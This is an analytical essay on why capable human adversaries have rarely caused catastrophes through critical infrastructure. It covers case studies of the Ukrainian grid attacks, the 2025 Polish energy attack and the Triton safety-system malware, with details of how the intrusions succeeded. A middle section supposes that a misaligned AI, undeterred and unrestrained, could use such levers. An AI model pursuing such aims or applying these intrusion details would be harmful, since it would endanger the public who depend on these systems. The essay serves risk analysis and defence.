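# Why capable human adversaries have rarely triggered existing destructive levers

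## The argument from the absence of catastrophe

A destructive lever is an existing system, such as a power grid, a chemical plant or an airliner, that can cause great harm if someone misuses it. People built these systems to supply electricity, water and fertiliser or to carry passengers, not as weapons. They are dangerous because of what they hold (fuel, poison, radioactive material) or because many people would suffer if they stopped.

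A power outage that lasts for weeks shuts down water pumps, refrigeration and hospitals. A few sites may supply a whole city's water, so tampering with them could sicken many people or leave them without a supply. Some chemical plants store enough toxic gas to kill people in the nearest town, and a damaged nuclear reactor can spread radioactive material over a region. An airliner is heavy, fast and full of fuel, and a hijacker at the controls can fly it into a building.

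Computers run much of this equipment. Engineers call them operational technology (OT) to distinguish them from the office networks that handle email and bills. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do (Stouffer, Pease et al., 2023). One common type is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that opens a valve, starts a pump or trips a breaker. NIST's glossary entry *programmable logic controller* describes it as a solid-state control system whose memory the user can program for jobs such as logic, timing and counting. An intruder who reprograms a utility's PLCs can move machinery rather than just steal information such as email.

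States, terrorists and disloyal employees have had decades to turn such systems against the people they serve, but large disasters caused this way are rare. Pakistan Today's *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2013) asked why, if a determined enemy had the opportunity for such an attack, it had not already acted. It also quoted James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, who had told Congress he saw only a "remote chance" of a major cyberattack causing long and widespread disruption in the following two years.

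### The argument in premises

The question suggests an argument, which runs like this:

1. Capable enemies have existed for decades.
2. If the levers had poor protection, some enemy would have caused a catastrophe with one of them.
3. This has hardly happened.
4. So the levers have good protection.

Capable human adversaries have rarely triggered existing destructive levers, and the September 11 attacks of 2001 are the clearest exception. Stronger claims are usually narrower in scope. In 2020, James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote in CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, "There has never been a catastrophic cyberattack." He was writing only about hacking, and he reserved the word "catastrophe" for events with mass casualties and destruction. His definition excludes a blackout of a few hours, even one caused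 by hackers, as happened in Ukraine.

One exception is enough to rule out the strongest form of the conclusion, that every lever is well protected against every enemy. That leaves the weaker conclusion that attacks of this kind rarely succeed because the levers are well protected.

Few people would dispute that capable enemies exist. CSIS itself counted China and Russia as able to carry out damaging cyberattacks on the United States. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 2, which assumes that an enemy who could cause a catastrophe would have done so. *Cybersecurity and AI*, a Center for AI Safety essay from about early 2024, rejects that assumption. It attributes the lack of routine infrastructure failures more to potential attackers' reluctance than to the systems' security, and calls the result a "cyberattack overhang", a stock of possible attacks that nobody has yet chosen to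 carry out. CSIS takes much the same record as a reason to speak of catastrophe cautiously if at all, while the Center for AI Safety takes it as a warning.

The record alone cannot settle this, because at least five explanations predict it.

### Five explanations for the same record

**Barriers.** A barrier is anything that stops an adversary from reaching or operating a lever, such as passwords, guards, separated networks or police work. Most people have this explanation in mind when they call a system secure. Some barriers stop adversaries long before they reach the target. In *Where Are All the Terrorist Attacks?* (2010), written just after police arrested a suspect in the failed Times Square car bombing, security writer Bruce Schneier argued that the attack itself is the easiest part of terrorism. The hard part, he argued, is assembling people, a plot and materials without a slip that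 leads to arrest. There is also evidence against this explanation, at least for digital barriers. According to a report by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cited by the Center for AI Safety, the agency often needed subpoenas to find out who owned a vulnerable infrastructure system, and owners failed to repair most of the detected problems within the same year.

A **buffer** limits the harm after someone has reached the lever. Examples include spare capacity, automatic shutdown, and a crew that can run the plant by hand. CSIS describes both a barrier and a buffer at waterworks. Utilities control their treatment chemicals in ways that make a mass release difficult, which is the barrier. The buffer is that most utilities hold too little to poison a large river or lake, and the water would soon dilute whatever escaped. CSIS adds that people repair things quickly. It cites the 2003 blackout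 in the eastern United States, after which power returned within days, and the Second World War, when planners expected bombing to break civilian morale and production, but production recovered.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the opposite view, that power grids and water systems are more fragile than they look, and notes that large transformers can take years to replace. Both views can be right, because a system that recovers quickly from a fault that leaves its equipment intact may take much longer to recover from an attack that destroys the equipment.

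**Deterrence.** An adversary capable of the harm may hold back for fear of punishment or retaliation. CSIS thinks this fear restrains America's main opponents. In its view, they accept the risk of exposure for espionage and lesser coercion, but they will not risk a catastrophic attack because the United States might trace it to them and respond. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund think tank, suggests that remote attackers have stopped short of causing mass death because that would bring in the US military.

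Restraint means not using a lever that one could use, for whatever reason, and deterrence is one form of it. A government that spares a rival's grid because the two countries trade, or a militant who won't poison children because he thinks it wrong, shows restraint without being afraid of anyone. Deterrence requires a threat that someone can carry out, but self-interest and moral limits work without one.

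Most adversaries may have no motive to cause a catastrophe. According to CSIS, states use hacking mainly for espionage and political pressure, and skilled criminals see almost no money in wrecking a power station. CSIS's evidence about states is their conduct over two decades, which fear of retaliation would explain as well as lack of interest would. On terrorists, Schneier (2018), in *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?*, quotes an Atlantic article saying that cyberattacks often lack the visible carnage they seek, and that a group may struggle to claim credit for an attack that is hard to trace. Difficulty in tracing attacks has the opposite effect on states, because it weakens deterrence. Schneier's own explanation is that there are very few terrorists.

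**Lack of skill or resources.** People who want to cause mass harm may be unable to do it. CSIS held in 2020 that non-state groups and most states could not cause any level of physical damage by hacking. Such an attack takes planning, reconnaissance and purpose-built tools, and to have a mass effect it must hit either a few central targets or many targets at once. Rob Graham, a security researcher whom Schneier quotes, suggests that violent people and technical people barely overlap because they have different motivations.

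Skill and barriers are harder to separate than the list implies. When a burglar fails to pick a lock, one can attribute the failure to the lock or to the burglar's lack of skill. Both explanations fit the historical record equally well, but the choice between them matters a great deal when predicting whether a more skilful burglar would succeed.

These explanations can also all be true, each for different adversaries. According to CSIS, deterrence and self-interest restrain capable states, criminals find other activities more profitable, and everyone else lacks the skill. If so, the absence of catastrophe has several causes, and removing one would not necessarily affect the others.

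### A product of four factors

A simple product shows where each explanation acts:

**expected catastrophes = number of adversaries × share who want mass harm × share of those who try × success rate**

The *number of adversaries* counts the states, groups and individuals hostile to the society over some period. The *share who want mass harm* is the fraction of them for whom a catastrophe would be a goal, and lack of motive keeps it low. The *share of those who try* is the fraction of these who make a serious attempt, meaning an action that aims to cause major physical harm through a lever and has a real prospect of causing that harm. Deterrence lowers this share, and so does lack of skill, since a plot with no real prospect does not count. The *success rate* is the share of serious attempts that cause the intended harm, and barriers and buffers mainly lower this rate.

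The product is an accounting device that simplifies a good deal. It assumes that each adversary makes at most one attempt. It also treats the factors as independent, although strong barriers deter attempts as well as defeat them, so some of the effect of good protection appears as a low share of adversaries who try.

Risk analysts use similar formulas. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates expected annual loss by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. It covers nine scenarios in which people use AI for hacking. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change the factors in one of those scenarios, and their answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of actors and of attempts, than for probabilities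 of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, but the spread in answers still suggests that the early factors in the product may be the hardest to estimate.

Even a small share of a large population can be enough people to matter. Fortune (2017) estimated from opinion polls that tens of thousands of men of military age might hold extremist views, and asked why attacks did not happen almost daily. Someone can hold such views without wanting mass death, or want it without trying to cause it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks that a large enough population will always contain some. He argues that the danger comes from the overlap between this group and the people who have the means, which becomes large when a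 technology gives everyone the means.

The product also shows why we can infer little about protection from a low count of catastrophes. In the invented numbers below, each row has 1,000 adversaries, a tenth of whom want mass harm.

| | Share of those who try | Success rate | Expected catastrophes | Expected catastrophes if all who want harm try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong protection, little restraint | 50% | 2% | 1 | 2 |
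| Weak protection, strong restraint | 2% | 50% | 1 | 50 |

An observer could not tell these two worlds apart by counting catastrophes alone. They would also need to know how many adversaries made a serious attempt and what stopped them.

### Why the answer matters for AI

The last column of the table covers the case in which a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, tries to use one of these levers. If barriers and buffers explain the record, they would hinder the AI too. A valve that only a person on site can turn is no easier for an AI to reach than for a human intruder, and a reservoir dilutes poison no matter who releases it. If restraint explains the record, that protection may be absent, because restraint depends on the adversary and a new adversary may not have it.

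A weaker version of the same worry applies to people who use AI as a tool. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than states do, so AI that gave them a state's skills would not make them as cautious as a state.

Barriers that have stopped human intruders have been tested only against human levels of skill, and a more capable intruder might get past some of them. A lack of motive among humans is also not evidence either way about what an AI would want.

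Those who doubt that the human record is reassuring reply that a misaligned AI might not fear punishment or share the self-interest that held human adversaries back. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that such a system "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Such an AI might also escape the limits of skill, labour and time that kept most human groups from making a serious attempt.

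## Russian attacks on the Ukrainian and Polish power grids, 2015 to 2025

Russian state hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015, 2016 and 2022. No other known adversary has had as much practice at attacking a power grid through its computers, and few have had less reason to hold back. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in the Donbas region, and in February 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. If restraint were the main thing keeping power grids safe, one would expect a catastrophic blackout in Ukraine, but the largest of these blackouts with published figures lasted about six hours.

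In December 2025 hackers attacked the energy system of Poland, a NATO member. European governments blame Russia for that attack too. The hackers got past most of the barriers they met, but the supply of heat and power continued.

### Four attacks on Ukraine's grid

Electricity reaches homes through substations, where breakers connect and disconnect the lines. Distribution companies open and close many of these breakers from a control room. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control software of three Ukrainian distribution companies within half an hour and opened the breakers.

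About 225,000 customers lost power, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat reports and a security training institute. The hackers caused the outage by operating the power companies' own software as an employee would. Malware called BlackEnergy 3 had given them access to the companies' office networks, where they stole passwords that let them into the control systems. The malware couldn't have caused the outage itself, though news reports blamed it. A second program, KillDisk, wiped computers to slow the repairs, and the hackers flooded a call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not report the outage.

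The attack took about 19 months to prepare. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) traces it back to May 2014, when the hackers sent infected emails to the companies' staff. They needed about five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. Maschmeyer and most other analysts attribute the attack to Sandworm, a hacking group within Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU.

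Nineteen months of work produced six hours of darkness for less than one percent of the population. The companies' staff switched to manual operation and reclosed the breakers themselves. Maschmeyer puts the lost electricity at about 0.015 percent of what Ukraine used in a day. E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on the national grid as low, though they expect that the companies saw it as high or critical. The recovery was also incomplete. Two months later all three companies were still running their networks under constraints, according to a US government alert that CISA publishes. (The American team behind the alert relied on interviews and could not review the technical evidence independently.)

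The barriers had performed badly. The remote connections into the control networks seem to have lacked two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and nobody appears to have monitored those networks for intruders. Maschmeyer reports that all the affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier but none acted on it. Operators ended the blackout by switching to manual operation, which served as a buffer.

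A year later Sandworm tried something more ambitious. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, its malware disconnected a substation near Kyiv and cut 202.9 megawatts of supply. Maschmeyer estimates from average consumption that this was enough for around 600,000 Ukrainian households. This time the malware itself issued the commands, and the security company Dragos thought that a coordinated attack on several sites with it could cause a few days of outages. The malware could also switch off protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a fault threatens to damage it. (In 2017 intruders went after the safety system of a Saudi plant in a similar spirit.)

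The part of the malware that might have done lasting damage failed because the hackers made a simple error. They had not noticed that the equipment it targeted read network addresses in reverse order, so the commands they sent were meaningless. The grid operator had learned from the 2015 attack, and its staff switched to manual control and restored all power in 75 minutes.

In April 2022, about six weeks after the full invasion, Sandworm attacked Ukraine's grid again with a new version of its 2016 malware. The Slovak security company ESET and Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that the hackers had set it to disconnect high-voltage substations on the evening of 8 April, and that defenders stopped it before then. A Ukrainian official said two million people would otherwise have lost power. That estimate assumes the malware would have worked, and the 2016 version largely failed.

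The fourth attack, on 10 October 2022, did cause an outage. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported a year later that Sandworm had been in the utility's network since at least June and, as in 2015, had used the utility's own control software to trip the breakers. Mandiant did not name the utility or say how many people lost power or for how long.

| Attack | Preparation | Loss | Restoration | What kept the effect small |
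|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 19 months | About 225,000 customers | Within 6 hours | Staff reclosed breakers manually |
| December 2016 | 31 months, including the 19 before the first attack | 202.9 megawatts | 75 minutes | Errors in the malware, manual control |
| April 2022 | Since February 2022 or earlier | No confirmed outage | None needed | Early detection |
| October 2022 | About 4 months | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unclear, though the attack hit a single utility |

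Early detection is a barrier and manual control is a buffer, but the faulty addresses were neither. They were the attacker's own mistake, which a more careful attacker would not have made. The April 2022 attack is the only one in which a barrier was clearly the main thing that limited the damage.

### Malware and missiles on the same grid

The outage of October 2022 coincided with the start of Russia's mass missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's energy system. Eight days into that campaign, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the strikes had destroyed 30 percent of the country's power stations. On 23 November, a single wave of missiles temporarily left most of Ukraine's consumers without electricity. The International Energy Agency reported in 2024 that missiles and drones had damaged about half of Ukraine's large substations in 2022 and 2023. By comparison, the most sophisticated grid malware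 Russia has used disabled one substation for an hour and a quarter.

Cyberattacks and missile strikes differ mainly in how the damage is repaired. A person can close a breaker that a hacker has opened, but a transformer destroyed by a missile must be replaced, which is slow. Manual operation, which ended the blackouts of 2015 and 2016, does little when equipment is lost. Malware that physically wrecked transformers or turbines would have an effect closer to a missile's, and the attempt on the relays in 2016 suggests that Sandworm was working towards this.

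Restraint is a poor explanation for why Russian malware did so little damage to Ukraine's grid from October 2022 onwards. Russia was firing missiles at power stations in winter, so neither moral scruple nor fear of Ukrainian retaliation was stopping it from attacking the grid. Limited ability and good defence are better explanations.

They don't account for everything, however. A state with missiles has little need to spend months on malware that achieves less, so the small number of known cyberattacks on the grid during the war may partly reflect a preference for missiles. Russia may also have kept its best tools for other targets. The case for ruling out restraint is even weaker before 2022. Both early blackouts came a few days before Christmas, the second while most people were asleep, and a Ukrainian government adviser told Maschmeyer that he thought the second was meant mainly to cause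 psychological distress. If the hackers wanted to frighten people, the short outages should not count as serious attempts at long ones that good protection defeated.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

The Polish attack came during snowstorms and low temperatures. It hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and pipe the leftover heat to buildings. The larger plant heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The attackers did not ask for a ransom. The main account, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by Poland's national computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, describes the attacks as purely destructive and compares them to arson.

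Each wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation that normally has no staff. A controller there reports to the distribution company and carries out its remote commands. The hackers ruined these controllers by loading corrupted firmware onto some, which made them restart endlessly, and deleting the files on others. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. Generation continued because the turbines and solar panels didn't depend on that link.

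Getting in had required little ingenuity. At every site a firewall faced the internet and accepted logins without a second proof of identity. The controllers behind it still had the passwords with which the manufacturer had shipped them. CERT Polska adds that the industry commonly reuses the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so that one stolen password may have opened several farms. Some controllers could check whether new firmware was genuine, but nobody had switched the check on. (A known flaw would have let the hackers bypass it anyway.)

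The same investigation describes something close to an experiment on whether better barriers would have helped. At some farms, the hackers logged in to the computers that display the state of the substation, using a password that the installer had left unchanged, and wiped them. At others, the installer had set a different password, which the hackers tried and failed to break, and those computers survived. The attacker and the method were the same, so the password probably made the difference. Changing it was an ordinary precaution that the other farms could have taken at almost no cost.

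CERT Polska thinks the hackers had enough access to have had a chance of stopping the farms from generating. But it also reports that losing all 30 farms together would not have destabilised the Polish grid under that day's conditions. A grid operator keeps reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station, and 30 small sites are a modest loss by comparison. This is the report's most important finding for judging how dangerous the attack was, but it applies only to those farms and that period. Many other sites had similar equipment, and the finding does not establish how many an attacker would have to disconnect at once to exhaust the reserves.

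The intruders had far more time at the large heat and power plant. CERT Polska found traces of intruders from March 2025, nine months before the attack, but could not confirm that the same group was responsible for both. The intruders stole the plant's database of user accounts and took a particular interest in industrial control systems. On 29 December they sent a wiper, a program that destroys data, to the computers on the plant's network. Antivirus software missed it, but another security program detected changes to decoy files it had placed on the machines and halted the wiper on more than 100 computers where it was already running. The hackers tried a modified version the same day and failed again, though they overwrote data on the disks of at least one server.

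The hackers had defeated the large plant's firewall, passwords and antivirus software before one of the last remaining barriers stopped them. It is unclear how much harm that barrier prevented, because destroying data on a plant's computers doesn't necessarily stop its boilers, and CERT Polska does not estimate how long heating would have continued.

The hackers got furthest at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water by halting the programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that ran them, and locked the PLCs with a new password. Poland's prime minister had mentioned attacks on two heat and power plants in January, as The Hacker News' *Hackers Breach Polish Power Plant* (2026) points out, but CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) published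 these details only on 8 August.

The hackers had reached the plant through a wind farm. The two sites' only connection was that both had devices on a private mobile-phone network, which distribution companies use to communicate with remote equipment. Operators regarded this network as closed to outsiders, but its configuration let any device on it contact any other, and the plant's device still had its default password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route and says that the same configuration was common in Poland and probably is common in other countries.

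The hackers were active in the plant's network from about 5:30 to 10:10 in the morning. Staff began restoring the controllers at about 7:30, while the intruders were still inside, by resetting the devices and reloading backup copies of the control programs. The plant stopped only briefly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The staff did not know they were under attack. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake. Buffers such as backups work the same way whether the cause is an attack or an engineer's mistake, which is one reason plants have them even when their operators have given little thought to hackers.

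The plant told CERT Polska about the stoppage only for information, and the investigation that followed took more than three months. If a victim mistakes an attack for an accident, the attack may never enter the public record.

Barriers were therefore weak in Poland, but the buffers (grid reserves, turbines that run without remote control, backups and alert staff) mostly worked. These buffers, much more than any barriers to entry, kept the success rate low in the previous section's product.

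Officials described a much narrower escape. A senior Polish minister said that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* (2026). The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026) said that the attack failed but could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska's figure of nearly half a million refers to customers who receive heat from the large plant. The British number looks like the same figure with electricity in place of heat, though the announcement may rest on unpublished intelligence. On the public evidence, the more plausible disaster is a loss of heating from the large plant, which could have been serious in a Polish winter.

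### Who attacked Poland

ESET and Dragos, the first companies to name a culprit, disagreed with the Polish investigators and pointed to Sandworm, the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. ESET based its judgement on the wiper and held it with medium confidence, according to ComplexDiscovery's *UK and EU impose first simultaneous cyber sanctions* (2026).

CERT Polska examined the same program and found only general similarities to Sandworm's earlier tools, too few for an attribution. It gave more weight to the servers and routers the hackers had used, which largely overlapped with the infrastructure of another group. Security companies call this group Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, and researchers link it to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. CERT Polska did not rule out that Sandworm had taken part in some way.

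In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed Centre 16, the FSB's signals intelligence arm, for the attack on Poland's grid, as The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* (2026) reports. Russia denies such operations. The attribution favours CERT Polska's view, but Britain and the EU did not publish their evidence, so it is hard to say how far it independently confirms that view. Infrastructure is probably a better clue here than the wiper's design, because programmers can imitate a wiper's general design after reading about it, while sharing a network of hijacked routers usually requires some contact with the people who run it.

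The dispute over attribution matters beyond the sanctions because the two groups have different records. Sandworm had been attacking power companies for a decade, so another attack would fit its pattern. The FSB group had long broken into energy companies, but CERT Polska knows of no earlier destructive attack publicly attributed to it. If the attribution to the FSB group is right, a group that had previously spied on such systems went on to damage them, and its years of apparent restraint were a poor guide to what it would do next.

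### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer offers a general explanation of why such attacks achieve so little. He regards hacking as a form of subversion, in which the attacker secretly exploits flaws in a system that someone else designed and makes that system do the damage. This is cheaper and less risky than open force. But the attacker has to find the flaws, get in without detection, learn how the system works and keep control of it until the effect occurs. He argues that this work puts three goals in conflict:

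- *Speed* is the time from the start of the operation to its effect.
- *Intensity* combines how badly the attack affects each target with how many targets it affects.
- *Control* is the attacker's command of the target system and of the consequences.

Other things being equal, a gain in speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the other two. A hurried attacker has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. One who wants a bigger effect must enter more systems, or more sensitive ones, which raises the risk that someone notices and removes the malware. Careful control takes time and usually means fewer targets. An attacker can maximise at most two of the three, which Maschmeyer calls the subversive trilemma. His example of a slow, well-controlled operation is Stuxnet, malware that took five years to develop and sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran.

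He tests the idea on five Russian operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, including both early blackouts. An attack on the election commission in 2014 took about three months to prepare, but the commission restored its systems from backups before the vote. NotPetya, a self-spreading program that destroyed data in 2017, took six months and had the largest effect of the five, enough to show up in Ukraine's GDP. But its creators lost control of it, and it caused unintended collateral damage. BadRabbit, later the same year, took twelve months and stayed under control but had little effect. The power grid attacks took the longest to prepare and were meant to have severe effects, but the blackouts lasted only hours.

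The pattern fits the trilemma, but the evidence is weaker than the table of results suggests. Maschmeyer counts 31 months of preparation for the second blackout, including the 19 months before the first. If one counts only the 12 months between the two, Sandworm built a more powerful weapon in less time and lost no speed. That result would also fit the trilemma, which predicts that an attacker who gains speed and intensity will lose control, and the malware did misfire. Only an operation that improved on all three at once would count clearly against the trilemma. With five cases and so many permitted outcomes, a good fit isn't very surprising.

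The Polish attacks came four years after Maschmeyer published the theory, so they make a fairer test of it. At the smaller plant, the hackers stopped the turbine eleven days after their first scan of the mobile network, whereas the Ukrainian blackout of 2015 took nineteen months. The whole Polish operation took longer than eleven days, because the hackers already had access to the wind farm by the time of that scan. In their haste, they looked for some of the plant's motor drives in the wrong place and failed to connect to them, and staff began undoing the damage while the hackers watched. At the wind and solar farms, the hackers reached many sites quickly but did little to each, and their partly automated attack abandoned a section of the network whenever it failed on one device. The hackers spent the longest preparing to attack the large plant, which the most people depended on, but a security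 program there stopped the wiper twice.

All of this is roughly what the trilemma predicts, but the eleven days also show how much what attackers must give up for speed depends on the defender. Default passwords and an open internal network spared the hackers most of the work that is supposed to slow such operations. Maschmeyer's trade-off holds "all else equal", so an attacker facing weaker barriers can move faster with the same intensity and control.

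Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer leaves out several key factors when he concludes that hacking has limited usefulness. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that any operation that relies on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, whatever its purpose, and that hacking therefore becomes less attractive as the goal becomes more important and urgent. This reply supports the existence of the trade-off better than its size, because an attacker could face the trilemma in every operation and still achieve a great deal if the target were weak enough.

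Another difficulty is that Maschmeyer measures attackers' control partly by how quickly the victim neutralises the effect. By that measure, the hackers of 2015 had poor control because staff could reclose the breakers manually, and so did the hackers at the smaller Polish plant because staff had backups. Both results depended at least as much on the victims' preparations as on the attackers' choices. The same hackers' control would have looked excellent, with no more skill or months of study, if they had broken into a plant that had no backups and nobody who could run it manually.

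## The malware in a Saudi plant's safety system, 2017

The hackers in Ukraine and Poland mostly attacked equipment that delivers electricity or heat. In 2017 hackers attacked equipment that prevents explosions and poisonous gas leaks at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. They put malware, which researchers call Triton or Trisis, into the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. The malware could have blocked an emergency shutdown, but it accidentally triggered one twice, and the plant stopped without physical damage.

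### What a safety system does

A petrochemical plant has two sets of controls. Operators run production through a distributed control system, which adjusts temperatures, pressures and flows. A separate safety instrumented system monitors the process for danger. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* explains that this system consists of sensors, computers that evaluate the readings, and devices such as valves that bring the process to a safe state. A long 2019 E&E News investigation of the case compares Petro Rabigh's safety controllers to a household circuit breaker, because they act without waiting for a person. Such a system helps protect a plant against both faults and intruders.

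A hacker who opens a breaker on a power grid causes harm at once, but staff can end most of it by closing the breaker by hand. Disabling a plant's safety system causes no harm at first, and the staff may notice nothing because the plant runs as before. If pressure or temperature later passes a safe limit, by accident or because an intruder also controls production, nothing stops it, and it can cause irreversible harm such as an explosion.

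The controllers at Petro Rabigh protected burners and sulfur recovery units, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. Julian Gutmanis, who led the first investigation according to E&E News's sources, said the worst case was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide and explosions from high pressure and temperature. For comparison, E&E News cites the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people.

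### Two shutdowns

The hackers were in the company's office network by May 2017 and may have arrived much earlier. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), compiled from public reports, traces their entry to a poorly configured firewall. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) write in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the hackers were inside for almost a year before they reached the computer from which engineers program the safety controllers. These researchers worked for FireEye, the security company Petro Rabigh later hired to expel the hackers, so they probably had better evidence than anyone relying on public reports.

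Each controller also had a physical key, and nobody could load new software unless the key was in the "program" position. The staff had left some keys in that position.

On 2 June the hackers installed an early version of Triton on one such controller, and within minutes it shut the refinery down. Schneider Electric, the French company that makes the controllers, sent specialists, who ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory. They found little unusual and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. The refinery restarted after a week with the hackers still in its network. Analysts told E&E News that this was a missed chance to discover them.

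The hackers returned with a revised version, which copied itself to other controllers within hours. At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six infected controllers started an emergency shutdown. It was the weekend in Saudi Arabia. Miller and colleagues found that the hackers chose such hours so that fewer people would be there to answer alarms. The engineers in the control room saw nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor.

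This time the engineers searched more widely and found unusual traffic between the office network and computers in the plant. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company and part-owner of the complex, sent a team that included Gutmanis. The team found Triton and a lot of other malware. At first nobody could rule out a malicious insider. When the company changed its passwords and added codes as a second login step, the hackers found a way to intercept the codes. Aramco's team could not get rid of them, so the company turned to FireEye.

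Idaho National Laboratory reports that the second outage lasted ten days and led to about $938,000 in lost revenue. It also describes a complete shutdown of the facility, which is hard to reconcile with so small a loss, because Petro Rabigh sold more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $25 million a day. E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, which fits the revenue figure better, but the figure still looks low.

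### Who did it

Suspicion fell on Iran first. Suspected Iranian hackers had wiped tens of thousands of Saudi Aramco's computers in 2012, and FireEye found signs that a group linked to Iran had probed Petro Rabigh's network. But Iranian hackers had little record of breaking into complicated industrial systems, and other clues led to Moscow.

In October 2018, FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* stated with "high confidence" that the intrusion had support from the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, a Russian government institute in Moscow that does research for the country's military. According to CyberScoop, the hackers had used an internet address registered to the institute for reconnaissance, malicious activity and following press coverage of Triton. FireEye had no proof that the institute built Triton, and inferred only that it probably had the expertise to do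 so.

The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020. On 24 March 2022 prosecutors unsealed an indictment, dated June 2021, of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer who worked there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the charges, which include attempting to damage an energy facility. Prosecutors also allege that in 2018 Gladkikh and others researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

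### What the hackers wanted

Prosecutors allege that Gladkikh aimed to cause extensive damage to the refinery, and the choice of target supports them. FireEye argued, according to Tripwire, that the hackers had already reached the distributed control system and could have shut down the plant from there. Someone who wanted only an outage had no reason to go on to the safety system. The hackers also did not behave much like spies, since Miller and colleagues found no sign that they recorded keystrokes, browsed through files or stole large amounts of information.

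But the same investigation found that the hackers did not tamper with the production controls or the process, or even use their access to learn how the plant operated. To cause an explosion that August, they would have had to create a dangerous condition or wait for one to arise, and no public evidence suggests that they had begun to create one.

Preparation for later use explains why the hackers were interested in the safety system but not in production. E&E News's sources thought that the hackers had not meant to trigger the controllers and had wanted to keep their access until the right moment. Triton was mainly a tool for reading and changing the controllers' software remotely, which suits a hacker who plans to return. Miller and colleagues note that states often prepare such attacks as a contingency. Security officials call this pre-positioning, and Chinese hackers have done it in American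 utilities. The politics of the time also fit this explanation. Russia was on good terms with Saudi Arabia in 2017, and King Salman met President Putin in Moscow two months after the discovery. Russia had little reason to cause an explosion that summer, but it might have wanted the ability to cause one in a future crisis.

Some observers suggested instead that Petro Rabigh was a convenient place to practise before moving on to more important targets. The alleged interest in American refineries the following year is consistent with this. Other plants used the same controller model, so the hackers could have been practising even though they had tailored Triton to the exact model and software version at Petro Rabigh. Even a test would have been dangerous, because it took place in the safety system of a working refinery with people inside.

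Of these readings, the evidence best supports preparation, which could have included a test. Sabotage is still possible, because the hackers may have been waiting until Triton worked and been interrupted when they were discovered in August.

If the hackers were attempting sabotage, this was a serious attempt that failed, which is evidence of a low success rate. If they were still preparing, nobody had yet tried to cause a disaster, so the case is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed. E&E News writes that the hackers could have seized the rest of the plant and that "the outcome turned on the hackers' restraint." That may be too generous to the hackers. As far as anyone has reported, Triton never worked for long without setting off a shutdown, so there is no way to know whether they would have held back if it had.

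### Design and luck

Each safety controller contains redundant processors that run the same program and check one another. According to Idaho National Laboratory, investigators determined that the August shutdown began when the program code on these processors failed such a check. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The controllers responded to the failed check by shutting the process down safely. Engineers design this response mainly for faulty hardware and software, but an intruder's mistakes can also trigger it.

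The Russian malware that hit Kyiv's grid in 2016 also contained a serious error, but that error only made some of its commands meaningless. At Petro Rabigh, the equipment responded to the malware's error with a safe shutdown, and the second shutdown exposed the hackers.

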